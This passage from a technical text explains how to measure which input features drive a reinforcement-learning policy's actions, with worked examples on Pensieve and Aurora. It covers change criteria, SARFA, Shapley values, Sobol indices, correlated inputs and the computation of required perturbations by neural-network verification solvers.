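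The remaining option is to compare the raw scores that enter the softmax function, often by the sum of their squared differences. Adding the same number to every score increases this distance without changing any probability.

### Three features and three rankings

A policy with three actions shows how much the criterion matters. At the base input, its scores are (2.0, 1.8, 0). Shifting feature A by the permitted amount adds 2 to every score, shifting B raises the second score to 2.1, and shifting C raises the first score to 5.

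The squared score distance is 2² + 2² + 2² = 12 for A, 0.3² = 0.09 for B and 3² = 9 for C.

The exponentials of the base scores are 7.39, 6.05 and 1, which sum to 14.44. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.512, 0.419 and 0.069. Feature A multiplies all three exponentials by e², so the probabilities stay the same. Feature B raises the second exponential to 8.17 and the sum to 16.56. Feature C raises the first to 148.41 and the sum to 155.46. The total variation is ½(0.065 + 0.074 + 0.009) = 0.074 for B and ½(0.443 + 0.380 + 0.063) = 0.443 for C.

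| Feature | Scores after the shift | Squared score distance | Probabilities after the shift | Total variation | KL divergence | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 3.8, 2.0 | 12 | 0.512, 0.419, 0.069 | 0 | 0 | First |
| B | 2.0, 2.1, 0 | 0.09 | 0.446, 0.493, 0.060 | 0.074 | 0.011 | Second |
| C | 5.0, 1.8, 0 | 9 | 0.955, 0.039, 0.006 | 0.443 | 0.841 | First |

Perturbing feature A changes the action scores most, perturbing C changes the action probabilities most, and only perturbing B changes which action scores highest. The right criterion depends on how the policy runs. If it always takes the highest-scoring action, only B affects what it does. If it samples from the probabilities, C has the largest effect, and A doesn't affect the action in either case.

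Subtracting the mean score before comparing removes the effect of A. The squared distances become 0 for A, 0.06 for B and 6 for C, the same order as by probability. The two criteria can still disagree when the policy is already nearly certain. Raising the first score from 2 to 5 added 0.443 to its probability, but raising it again from 5 to 8 would add only 0.043. This matters for Pensieve, whose leading bit rate usually has a probability above 0.95. Changes in the scores show which features support such a decision, even though the probabilities barely move. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) blurred parts of a video game's screen. They got sharper maps of the important regions from scores than from probabilities, perhaps for this reason.

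### A comparison function and a tolerance

Zangooei and colleagues state all of their criteria in one form:

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every x in X and every permitted shift s

Here π(x) is the policy's action at input x, X is a region of base inputs, f is a function that compares the two actions, and d is the tolerance, the largest acceptable value of f.

For robustness, they use f(y, z) = |y − z|. If X contains a single base input and only feature j can shift, by up to e, the formula is equivalent to Sⱼ(e) ≤ d. The required perturbation is the smallest e at which this condition fails, except that an output change of exactly d still satisfies the condition.

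The exception can matter when actions come in levels. In their tests on Pensieve, Zangooei and colleagues set d to three levels and describe a violation as a change of more than three. However, the six pairs of bit rates they check for one direction of change include drops of exactly three levels. Only three of the pairs differ by more than three levels.

The function f can also depend on the direction of the change. For example, an engineer may expect that Aurora never lowers its sending rate when a larger share of packets arrives. To check this, Zangooei and colleagues let only the acknowledgment ratios shift, and only upwards, and set f(y, z) = y − z, the size of the fall in the action. A rise always passes because it makes f negative. They call such a property monotonicity, and the tolerance allows for small, harmless falls. Their general formula for an increasing policy uses z − y, which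 would limit rises instead, but their explanation in words and their Aurora tests both limit falls.

Counting only rises or only falls in the output can reverse the ranking of features. Suppose that shifting one feature can raise the sending rate by 5 percent or lower it by 1 percent, and shifting another can move it by 3 percent either way. The policy is more sensitive to the first feature by largest change in either direction, but more sensitive to the second if only falls count. An operator worried about overloading a link would count only rises.

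The same form covers comparisons between two policies, such as a trained network and a simple baseline that engineers already trust. Zangooei and colleagues leave unordered actions to future work. They also leave out action probabilities, because softmax is not piecewise linear and many verifiers cannot encode it. A verifier can still check a limit on the ratio of two probabilities, because ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ turns it into a limit on the difference between two scores.

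### Random continuous actions

Aurora draws its action from a normal distribution, so two runs on the same input usually give different actions. Zangooei and colleagues therefore compare the means of the distributions, so that this randomness isn't mixed with the effect of the perturbation.

For Aurora, Zangooei and colleagues look for perturbations that turn an increase in the sending rate into a decrease. The mean of the output distribution must be at least μ before the perturbation and at most −μ after it, where μ is half the standard deviation σ. When the two means are exactly μ and −μ, the chance that the first draw is positive and the second is negative is Φ(μ/σ)², where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. They give this chance as about 40 percent, but Φ(0.5)² is about 48 percent. Even if the mean stayed at μ, random sampling would produce a positive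 draw followed by a negative one 21 percent of the time.

When the spread is fixed, comparing means ranks features in the same order as KL divergence or total variation. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same σ is the squared difference in means divided by 2σ², and the total variation also grows with the difference in means. This no longer holds if the network also outputs the spread. Perturbing a feature might leave the mean at zero but raise σ from 0.1 to 1, which makes the actions far more erratic. Comparing only means would give that feature a sensitivity of zero.

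### Explaining one chosen action

Comparing all the scores can also mislead when the aim is to explain why an agent chose a particular action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s, and choose the action with the highest estimate.

In one chess position, the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. Removing White's own queen changes the value of every move, so raw value differences mark that queen as important even though it plays no part in the trap. This queen resembles feature A. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, so criteria that compare all the action probabilities mark the pawn as important even though removing it doesn't change the value of the chosen move.

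Their score, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is designed to give both pieces low values. Let â be the chosen action, s the original state and s′ the perturbed state. P(s, a) is the softmax of the Q-values over all actions, and P₋(s) is the softmax over all actions except â. The score S is then

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

K = 1 / (1 + KL(P₋(s′)‖P₋(s)))

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Δp is the fall in the chosen action's share. It is zero when a perturbation shifts all the values equally, as removing the queen roughly does. K is 1 when the other actions keep their relative values, and it falls toward 0 as those relative values change. S is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, so it is low if either is low.

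In the three-feature example, with the scores read as Q-values, feature A has Δp = 0 and therefore S = 0. Feature B has Δp = 0.065 and K = 0.995, which gives S = 0.12. Feature C raises the chosen action's share, so Δp is −0.443, K is 1 and S is −1.59. This is outside the range of 0 to 1 that Puri and colleagues state, so the formula as printed doesn't handle perturbations that raise the chosen action's share. An analyst could set negative values of Δp to zero or report those features separately.

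The score also depends on the unit of the Q-values. For example, a chess engine can express its evaluations in pawns or in hundredths of a pawn. The numbers in hundredths are 100 times larger, so softmax would turn them into probabilities near 0 or 1, which changes both Δp and K.

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA with forty chess players and fifteen puzzles. Players saw either a plain board or one with the important pieces highlighted by one of three methods. They solved 72 percent of the puzzles with SARFA's highlights, 57 percent with no highlights, 41 percent with Greydanus and colleagues' method, and 25 percent with Iyer and colleagues' method, which uses the raw change in the chosen action's Q-value. Players therefore did worse with either of the last two methods than with no highlights, although the paper's text describes Iyer and colleagues' maps as marginally better than no map.

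In a second test, three expert players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles that each had a single correct move, and the majority decided each piece's label. SARFA's area under the ROC curve was 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen important piece scored higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one 92 percent of the time. The harmonic mean of Δp and K did better than either alone, and better than their average, geometric mean or minimum. The area stayed at 0.92 after Puri and colleagues removed a random piece that the experts had considered unimportant.

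These tests are good evidence that SARFA finds the pieces that people consider relevant to a move, which may differ from the pieces that could change the engine's choice. If the other bishop move became the best one after the black pawn was removed, the pawn would matter under a criterion that counts changes in the chosen action. SARFA could still give the pawn a low score, because removing it also changes the relative values of the other moves.

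### Actions, value estimates and performance

Many training methods produce a second output that estimates the expected return from the current state. After shifting a feature, one can record this value estimate as easily as the action, but the two outputs can give quite different results. Greydanus and colleagues mapped them separately and found that the regions that mattered for the action were generally very different from those that mattered for the value estimate.

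Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish both outputs from performance, the return the agent actually earns. They hide features instead of shifting them. A feature's Shapley value, which SHAP approximates, is the average effect of revealing that feature, taken over all orders in which the features can be revealed.

Their grid example has two features, the coordinates x and y. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 at the goal. The best action from every square is north, and the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the row above. If the agent's position is unknown, the expected value is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers the expected value to 8, so y has a Shapley value of −0.5 for the value estimate. However, y contributes nothing to performance, because the agent goes north whether or not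 it knows y.

Conversely, a feature can change the action without affecting performance. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), a vehicle follows road signs through two junctions and turns at random if it cannot see the direction on a sign. At the first junction, seeing the direction raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, but both routes are equally long and the return is 8 either way. At the second junction, a wrong turn leads off the map, so hiding the direction lowers the expected return from 9 to 4.

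In noughts and crosses, Shapley values for the value estimate don't show which squares matter. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so every position has a value of zero and every square has a Shapley value of zero. But when the opponent has two marks in a row, the agent loses unless it blocks, so the two squares holding those marks contribute most to its performance.

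The 2025 paper builds these cases into a theory with three targets, each with its own rule for hidden features. For behaviour, the rule averages the action probabilities over the states the policy visits that match the known features. For predictions, it averages the value estimates over the same states. For outcomes, it measures the agent's expected return when the agent acts on those averaged probabilities whenever it is in the state under study and follows its normal policy elsewhere. For continuous actions, Beechey and colleagues explain the mean of the normal distribution, as Zangooei and colleagues do.

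The sign of a feature's effect can even depend on the target. In a two-letter version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent first guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue raises the probability of the best next guess and the expected return from acting on the clue. But it lowers the value estimate, because a clue of zero would have identified the code.

Signed changes can also cancel when an analyst averages them over many decisions. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's average contribution to an action's probability is zero over the states that the policy visits, because each contribution is a deviation from the average over those states. The same holds for value estimates. Sensitivity avoids this cancellation when d is an absolute difference, because it then averages absolute changes.

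Explaining performance requires information about the environment and takes much more computation than explaining an action. Exact Shapley values need results for every subset of features, and Aurora's 30 features have more than a billion subsets. For performance, each pair of a state and a subset is also a separate learning problem. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) reduces the computation by training one network that takes the state and the subset as inputs and estimates the return for every pair.

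### Reporting a range of thresholds

The analyst's choice of threshold can also change the ranking of features, as the crossing response curves showed. For example, three features might have response curves min(5e, 0.5), e and min(2e, 0.2), where each feature can shift by at most 1. The table gives the perturbation required to reach each threshold.

| Threshold | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Order of importance |
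|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.3 | None | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0.7 | None | 0.7 | None | 2, then 1 and 3 tied |
| 1.5 | None | None | None | All tied |

With a coarse threshold, some features have no finite required perturbation because their response curves level off, or reach the end of the permitted range, before the output has changed enough. These features all get an importance score of zero, whether they nearly reached the threshold or had no effect. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, features 1 and 3 both score zero, although feature 1 can change the output by 0.5 and feature 3 by only 0.2.

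If the threshold is very low, perturbing almost any feature can change the output enough to count, and the ranking depends on changes too small to affect the system.

It's therefore better to report the ranking over a range of thresholds, from the smallest change in the action that matters in practice to a value close to the largest change that any feature can cause. The breakpoint search that Yang and colleagues describe can automate this. It steps through the values of one parameter and, for each, finds the value of another at which the verifier's result switches. If a feature never changes the action enough to reach a threshold, its sensitivity at the largest permitted shift shows how close it came and allows it to be ranked against other features that also fell short.

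For a discrete action, the range can be measured over levels, probabilities or the margin. Counting only changes in the chosen action can be very coarse when the policy is confident. If Pensieve's leading bit rate has a probability of 0.95, its score is at least ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 higher than the next-highest score. If changing a feature can close only part of that gap, the chosen bit rate never changes and the feature has no finite required perturbation, even if it can make the second choice ten times as likely.

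If no change to a feature reaches the threshold at some base input, the required perturbation there is infinite, which makes the mean over all base inputs infinite too. The mean of the reciprocals is finite but, like other averages, can hide large differences between decisions. Reporting the share of base inputs at which changing the feature can reach the threshold shows how often the feature matters, and reporting the median required perturbation among those inputs shows how much.

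## How the perturbation is chosen: units, correlated inputs and combinations

Shifting the inputs differently can reverse the ranking of features, even under the same change criterion. Analysts have to choose a unit for the shifts and decide whether to allow inputs that could never occur, whether to shift features alone or together, and how to treat readings from earlier time steps.

### Units

Suppose a policy's output is 2a + 0.01b, where a runs from 0 to 1 and b from 0 to 1,000. Shifting a by 1 changes the output by 2, while shifting b by 1 changes it by 0.01, so a ranks first. Shifting each feature across its whole range changes the output by 2 for a and by 10 for b, so b ranks first. The importance ranking also reverses, because changing the output by 0.5 takes a smaller shift in a (0.25, against 50 in b) but a smaller share of the range in b (5 percent, against 25 percent in a).

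We can fix this by giving each feature a scale kⱼ and shifting it by up to e·kⱼ. The sensitivity becomes Sⱼ(e·kⱼ) and the required perturbation becomes Rⱼ(t)/kⱼ. Common scales are the feature's range, its standard deviation in logged data, and the error of the sensor that measures it. In the table, a is spread evenly over its range, b has a standard deviation of 40, and the sensors for a and b can be wrong by 0.01 and 5 respectively.

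| Scale | kₐ | k_b | Change from a | Change from b | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 | a |
| Range | 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 10 | b |
| Standard deviation | 0.29 | 40 | 0.58 | 0.4 | a |
| Sensor error | 0.01 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | b |

Scaling a perturbation by a feature's range requires only the feature's minimum and maximum. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska use this method for Pensieve in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*. But one extreme value can set the scale. Pensieve's download times can reach 86 seconds, so a tenth of the range is more than eight seconds. That is more than twice the average time a four-second chunk can take to download without stalling playback.

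The standard deviation reflects how much a feature usually varies. Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008) illustrate this in *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* with a sum of four independent inputs that have equal weights and standard deviations of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The slopes are all equal, but the inputs account for about 3, 13, 30 and 53 percent of the output's variance. For a control policy, however, the logged variation depends partly on the policy. A good heating controller uses the indoor reading to hold the room close to 20 degrees, so that reading might have a standard deviation of only 0.2 degrees, against 6 degrees for the outdoor reading. The shifts that changed the boiler's power by a kilowatt, half a degree indoors and eight degrees outdoors, are then 2.5 and 1.3 standard deviations, so the outdoor sensor replaces the indoor one at the top of the ranking.

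Sensor error is the natural scale for perturbations if an engineer is worried about noise. Using it requires an error specification for every sensor. Many policy inputs are ratios or trends that software computes from several measurements, so their errors must be calculated from the errors in those measurements.

An analyst can describe packet loss by the send ratio or by the share of packets acknowledged. The two are not proportional, so multiplying by a constant can't convert a shift in one into a shift in the other. The analyst can avoid choosing between them by measuring shifts in percentiles of the logged data, which stay the same under any increasing transformation and reverse under a decreasing one. However, percentiles never go beyond the logged values, so they can't be used to test the policy on readings outside the logged range.

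### Inputs that cannot occur

Changing one feature while holding the others fixed can produce an inconsistent input. Suppose Pensieve's last four-second chunk had a bit rate of 1,200 kbps, and so a size of about 4.8 megabits, and took two seconds to download at 2.4 megabits per second. If an analyst doubles only the throughput reading, the throughput and download time imply a chunk of 9.6 megabits, while the bit rate still implies 4.8. Training included no such inputs, so it did not ensure that the policy would respond to them sensibly.

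Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, showed how such inputs distort a ranking. (A 2021 version, with Zhou as third author, is titled *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*.) They studied permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the rows of a data set and records how much the model's error grows. If the data include both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling either one can produce rows that describe pregnant men.

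One simulation used data generated from a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 each had a weight of 1, so a correct ranking would tie them. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all gave the right order. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked both above features 3 to 5, and often above feature 9, whose weight was 1.2, while linear models still gave the right order.

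Hooker and Mentch attribute this to extrapolation. Because the two features are so strongly correlated, the training data contain almost no rows in which feature 1 is high and feature 2 is low, but shuffling creates many. In a simpler test, they trained 100 neural networks on data in which only one of two correlated features affected the result. Predictions varied much more between networks away from the training data, and this variation can make an irrelevant feature look important.

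A stuck sensor or an attacker can produce input combinations that a working system never would. An engineer who wants to know how the policy responds to these combinations should include them in the analysis, but they are misleading when the aim is to explain ordinary decisions.

One remedy is to allow only possible inputs. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska add such domain constraints to their verifier and can infer some of them from data. If a variable takes only a few distinct values, they restrict it to those values; otherwise they use its lowest and highest observed values as limits. This inference treats each variable separately, so an engineer has to add relations between variables by hand. For example, chunk size is the product of throughput and download time, and a verifier that accepts only linear constraints has to approximate that relation.

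Exact constraints can also prevent a feature from changing on its own. Any two of chunk size, throughput and download time determine the third, so none of them can change while the other two are fixed, and each has a sensitivity of zero. The engineer can instead shift the network speed and recalculate every feature that depends on it. The resulting input is possible, but the test then measures the effect of network speed and can't separate the effect of the throughput readings from that of the download times.

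Another remedy is conditional sampling, which draws new values for a feature only from those that occur with the current values of the other features. It requires a model of how the features are related. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, transform each feature to a normal distribution, predict it from the others, add shuffled prediction errors to the predictions, and transform the result back. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are related in the way jointly normal variables are.

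In a regression model of Boston house prices, free shuffling gave the feature ZN, which measures zoning for large plots, an importance of about 220, more than any other feature. Conditional sampling reduced it to 0.72. For a house with a predicted value of $6,000, SHAP attributed $448,000 to the property tax rate, because its calculation included impossible houses, including one with a predicted value of about minus $1 million. A neural network trained on the same data made less extreme extrapolations. The same two features ranked highest under both free shuffling and conditional sampling, although free shuffling made one of them about four times as important.

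Conditional sampling has its own drawback. It measures what a feature adds to the information in the others, so two features that carry the same information can both score close to zero. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct conditional importance, defined as the mean squared change in the output, for Hooker and Mentch's formula. For features 1 and 2 it falls from 0.167 when they are independent to 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9, because each nearly determines the other and so can vary little when the other is held fixed. Both then rank below feature 7, whose weight is only half as large.

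Hooker and Mentch also consider removing a feature and retraining the model without it. This avoids impossible inputs, but it only shows whether a new model needs the feature. An engineer examining a deployed policy wants to know whether that network uses it.

### Combinations

A safety controller might act on the higher of two thermometer readings, max(x₁, x₂). If both readings are 1, the top of the permitted range, neither can be raised. Lowering either one alone leaves the output at 1, but lowering both to 0.5 reduces it to 0.5. Perturbing one reading at a time therefore gives both features zero sensitivity and an infinite required perturbation, although together they determine the output completely.

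Shifting the two as a group reveals the effect, but the analyst has to know which features to group. Pensieve's 25 features form 300 pairs and 2,300 triples, and an effect may appear only when more than three features shift together.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, give a geometric argument against changing one input at a time. Suppose each input ranges from 0 to 1 and the base input is at the centre of the resulting cube. Moving one input by up to ½ reaches the centres of the faces but never the corners, so every tested point lies inside the ball that just touches the faces. The ball's share of the cube's volume in d dimensions is

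π^(d/2) / (2^d · Γ(d/2 + 1))

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The share is 52 percent in three dimensions and 0.25 percent in ten. With Pensieve's 25 features it would be about three parts in 100 billion. Even this is generous, as *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025) points out, because the tested points form only a cross inside the ball.

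The argument is strong against describing a whole policy from one base input. It is weaker when the question is what would happen to a particular decision if one sensor were wrong, because the only relevant inputs are those in which that sensor's reading alone changes. Correlated features also fill only a small part of the cube, so much of the unexplored volume may be impossible inputs. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) acknowledge two advantages of changing one input at a time: any change in the output must come from that input, and the model is less likely to crash near a familiar base point. They consider the method adequate only for a model proved to be linear.

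The Morris method is a compromise that needs relatively few evaluations. It repeats one-at-a-time shifts from random base points. In *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, Iooss and Lemaître (2014) measure a feature's influence by the mean absolute change divided by the size of the shift. A large standard deviation shows that the effect varies between base points, either because the response is curved or because the feature interacts with others. With r repetitions and d features, the method takes r(d + 1) evaluations, so ten repetitions on Pensieve's 25 features would take 260.

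### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', let all the inputs vary at once and divide the variance of the output among them. Let Y be the output, Xⱼ feature j, and X₋ⱼ all the other features. The first-order index Fⱼ and the total index Tⱼ are

Fⱼ = Var(E[Y | Xⱼ]) / Var(Y)

Tⱼ = E[Var(Y | X₋ⱼ)] / Var(Y)

Fⱼ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned only the value of feature j. Tⱼ is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned the values of all the other features. When the features are independent, Tⱼ equals Fⱼ plus the shares due to all interactions that involve feature j.

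Suppose the two thermometers' readings are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance of max(x₁, x₂) is 1/18. Given x₁, the average output is (1 + x₁²)/2, with variance 1/45, so F₁ is 0.4. By symmetry F₂ is also 0.4, the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.2, and both total indices are 0.6. The indices therefore reveal influence that was not visible in the shifts from (1, 1).

A feature can matter even if its first-order index is zero. If the output is x₁x₂ and each input is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, knowing one input doesn't help predict the output, so both first-order indices are 0, but both total indices are 1. The total index is therefore the one to use when deciding which features to discard.

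Iooss and Lemaître report that estimating one input's index to within 10 percent can take 10,000 evaluations. That many evaluations take a long time with a slow simulator but little time with a small policy network. A greater drawback for safety work is that variance averages over states. A feature that changes the output by 10 in one state out of 10,000 has the same mean squared effect as one that changes it by 0.1 in every state. Measuring sensitivity at the rare state would show the large change.

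Correlation also makes the indices hard to interpret. Suppose Y = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Learning either input removes 95 percent of the variance in Y, so the first-order indices are both 0.95 and sum to 1.9. Each total index is only 0.05, because the other input already gives most of the information. For such cases, *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) recommends Shapley effects, which divide the variance into shares that sum to 1, here 0.5 for each input. With independent inputs, a Shapley effect is the feature's first-order index plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) illustrates for three inputs. Each thermometer would get 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

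### Shapley values

Shapley effects divide the variance over many inputs. To explain a single output, analysts use the Shapley value described earlier, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. In symbols, it is

φⱼ = (1/d!) Σ [v(P ∪ {j}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over all d! orders of the features, P is the set of features revealed before j, and v(P) is the expected output when only the features in P are known.

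For the thermometers at (1, 1), suppose an unknown reading counts as 0. Then v is 0 when neither reading is known and 1 when one or both are. The reading added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of ½, whereas lowering either reading alone had zero effect. Computing Shapley values exactly again requires v for every subset of features.

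The analyst also has to decide what replaces the unknown features. The interventional version draws them from the data regardless of the known values, which can produce impossible inputs. The conditional version draws them from cases that match the known values, which avoids impossible inputs but can assign importance to a feature the network doesn't use. Suppose the output is x₁, and x₂ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Both are standard normal and equal 1 in this case. Knowing x₂ alone raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9, so the conditional Shapley value is 0.45 for x₂ and 0.55 for x₁. The interventional values are 0 for x₂ and 1 for x₁.

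Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to body mass index, which wasn't an input to the model, because it correlates with features that were. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the view that such indirect influence should count because it can reveal that a model relies on a stand-in for a protected characteristic.

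Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on whether the analyst wants to explain the model or the data. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by each version, then set up to ten features to their average values in ranked order. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much more. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a drug response, they found more of those 40 genes with the conditional ranking.

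For an engineer asking what a trained policy responds to, the interventional version is usually the better choice. Required perturbation and sensitivity are interventional in this sense, because they hold the other features fixed and an unused feature always has zero sensitivity. Redrawing one feature conditionally on the others also gives an unused feature zero importance, because changing it cannot change the network's output. Only methods that average over unknown features, given the known ones, can assign importance to an unused feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the interventional and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent, and recommend that every study report its assumptions along with its ranking.

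### Histories

Many policies receive the same measurement from several time steps, and the analyst can shift one reading or all of them. Suppose a policy's output is 3h₁ − h₂ − h₃ − h₄, where h₁ is the latest reading and h₄ the oldest. This policy responds to the difference between the latest reading and the average of the three before it.

| Shift | Largest change in output | What it represents |
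|---|---|---|
| Latest reading by up to e | 3e | A brief glitch |
| All four by the same amount, up to e | 0 | A constant sensor offset |
| Each separately by up to e | 6e | Worst-case noise or an attacker |

The measurement therefore has no influence, some influence or a great deal, depending on how its history is shifted. The definition of sensitivity for a feature group uses separate shifts, which give the largest of the three values. Yang and colleagues define both importance and sensitivity for groups this way.

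Shifting each reading in a group separately tends to make features with longer histories look more important, because adding a reading can never lower the group's sensitivity. Pensieve takes eight throughput readings but only one buffer level, so a comparison of the two partly reflects the number of readings. An analyst can report the sensitivity of the latest reading as well as that of the whole group, or limit the total shift across the group. In two test cases, Dethise, Canini and Narodytska found the smallest shifts in throughput and download time that changed Pensieve's chosen bit rate. These were 20.0 and 6.2 percent of each feature's range, respectively, when all eight time steps could move, and 34.2 and 10.4 percent when only the latest could. If the response was roughly linear over these shifts, the latest step accounted for nearly 60 percent of the combined effect.

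A glitch also affects more than one decision. In the model of Aurora that Yang and colleagues verify, each new reading pushes the older ones back by one place, so a wrong reading stays in the input for ten decisions. In the four-reading example, a glitch of size e raises the first output by 3e and lowers each of the next three by e. Shifting only h₁ measures just the first effect. To measure them all, the analyst has to move the error back one place at each decision and record every output.

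Some errors last even longer. Because Aurora's latency ratio is relative to the lowest delay so far, one wrongly low reading raises every later ratio until the connection ends. Shifting a single ratio can't reproduce this error, so the analyst has to change the raw delay measurement and recalculate the features from it.

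## Required perturbations computed by formal verification

Testing individual shifts can give only an upper bound on a required perturbation. A verifier can find the value to any chosen precision, because each proof covers every shift up to a given size, including every combination of shifts within a feature group.

### Turning the question into constraints

A verifier searches for values that satisfy every constraint in a list. Some constraints describe the network, some limit how far the input can move, and the last requires the output to change. Any solution is a counterexample, which here means a permitted input that changes the output. If the verifier proves that no solution exists, no permitted input changes the output.

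A network's weighted sums are linear, so a solver can handle them directly. Each ReLU unit needs extra variables because its slope changes at zero. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska give each unit an output y, an auxiliary variable s and a switch z that must be 0 or 1. If w·x + b is the unit's weighted sum, the constraints are

y − s = w·x + b, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

s = 0 if z = 1, and y = 0 if z = 0

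When the sum is 3, z must be 1, which gives y = 3. When the sum is −2, z must be 0, which gives y = 0 and s = 2. So y always equals max(0, w·x + b).

Each feature under test can take any value from pⱼ − e·kⱼ to pⱼ + e·kⱼ, where pⱼ is the feature's base value and kⱼ its scale. All other features keep their base values. For a discrete action, the last constraint is that some other action scores higher than the original one. For a continuous action, it is that the output differs from the base output by at least t, and the analyst can check increases and decreases separately.

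The analyst then repeats the check with boxes of different sizes. Take the toy network N(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3) with base input x = 0, and suppose a change of 1.2 in the output counts. The required perturbation is 1.6. Bisection from an upper limit of 4 approaches it like this:

| Box size | Largest change in output | Verifier's result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Counterexample | 0 to 2 |
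| 1 | 0 | Proof | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | Proof | 1.5 to 2 |
| 1.75 | 1.5 | Counterexample | 1.5 to 1.75 |
| 1.625 | 1.25 | Counterexample | 1.5 to 1.625 |
| 1.5625 | 1.125 | Proof | 1.5625 to 1.625 |

At size 2, x − 3 is negative throughout the box, so the second unit is always off and only two cases remain. The output is 0 when the first unit is off and 2(x − 1) when it is on, which reaches 1.2 at x = 1.6.

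Bisection works because the boxes are nested. Every input within 1.75 of the base input is also within 2 of it, so a counterexample at one size is also a counterexample at every larger size, and a proof at one size covers every smaller size. As the box grows, the result therefore changes only once, from proof to counterexample, at the required perturbation. Domain constraints, such as a maximum buffer level, don't affect this argument because they exclude the same inputs at every size.

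A counterexample can shorten the search further. If the verifier returns x = 1.7 at size 2, the required perturbation is at most 1.7, so the analyst can lower the upper limit to 1.7. If the verifier runs out of time at some sizes, the analyst still knows that the required perturbation lies between the largest size with a proof and the smallest with a counterexample.

The same loop finds sensitivity if the analyst fixes the box and bisects on t. If no perturbation within the box changes the output by at least 1, none changes it by 2, so the result again switches only once as t increases. A mixed-integer solver can skip the bisection by maximising the output within a fixed box, or by treating e as a variable and minimising it.

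### Three kinds of solver

A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of units switched on and off. The network is linear and easy to check within each combination, but there can be too many combinations to try. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, note that checking a condition on a piecewise-linear network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Solvers differ in how they avoid trying every combination.

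Mixed-integer programming solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi are general tools for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. They typically start by letting each switch z take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but only approximate, and then fix the switches at 0 or 1 in turn. Zangooei and colleagues reduce the number of switches beforehand by finding units that cannot change state anywhere in the box.

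Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a logical search over cases with arithmetic that checks each case. Marabou is an SMT solver built for neural networks and can split a problem into parts that run in parallel. General SMT solvers also record each set of choices that leads to a contradiction and avoid repeating it. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) brings this technique to network verification in a tool called NeuralSAT.

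The third approach calculates bounds on every unit, layer by layer, and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. In the earlier example, 4·max(0, x₁) − 4·max(0, x₁ − 0.1), the output lies between 0 and 0.4 when x₁ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Bounding the two terms separately gives 0 to 2 and 0 to 1.6, so the bounds on their difference are −1.6 and 2, which are too loose to rule out a change of 0.6. Splitting the input box at x₁ = 0.1 tightens the bounds enough to rule it out. Below 0.1, the second unit is off and the output is at most 0.4. Above 0.1, both units are on and the formula simplifies to 0.4. Alpha-Beta-CROWN, which won the international competition for such verifiers from 2021 to 2023, uses this approach and can split either the input box or the states of the ReLU units. Zangooei and colleagues found that splitting the input box worked better on their problems.

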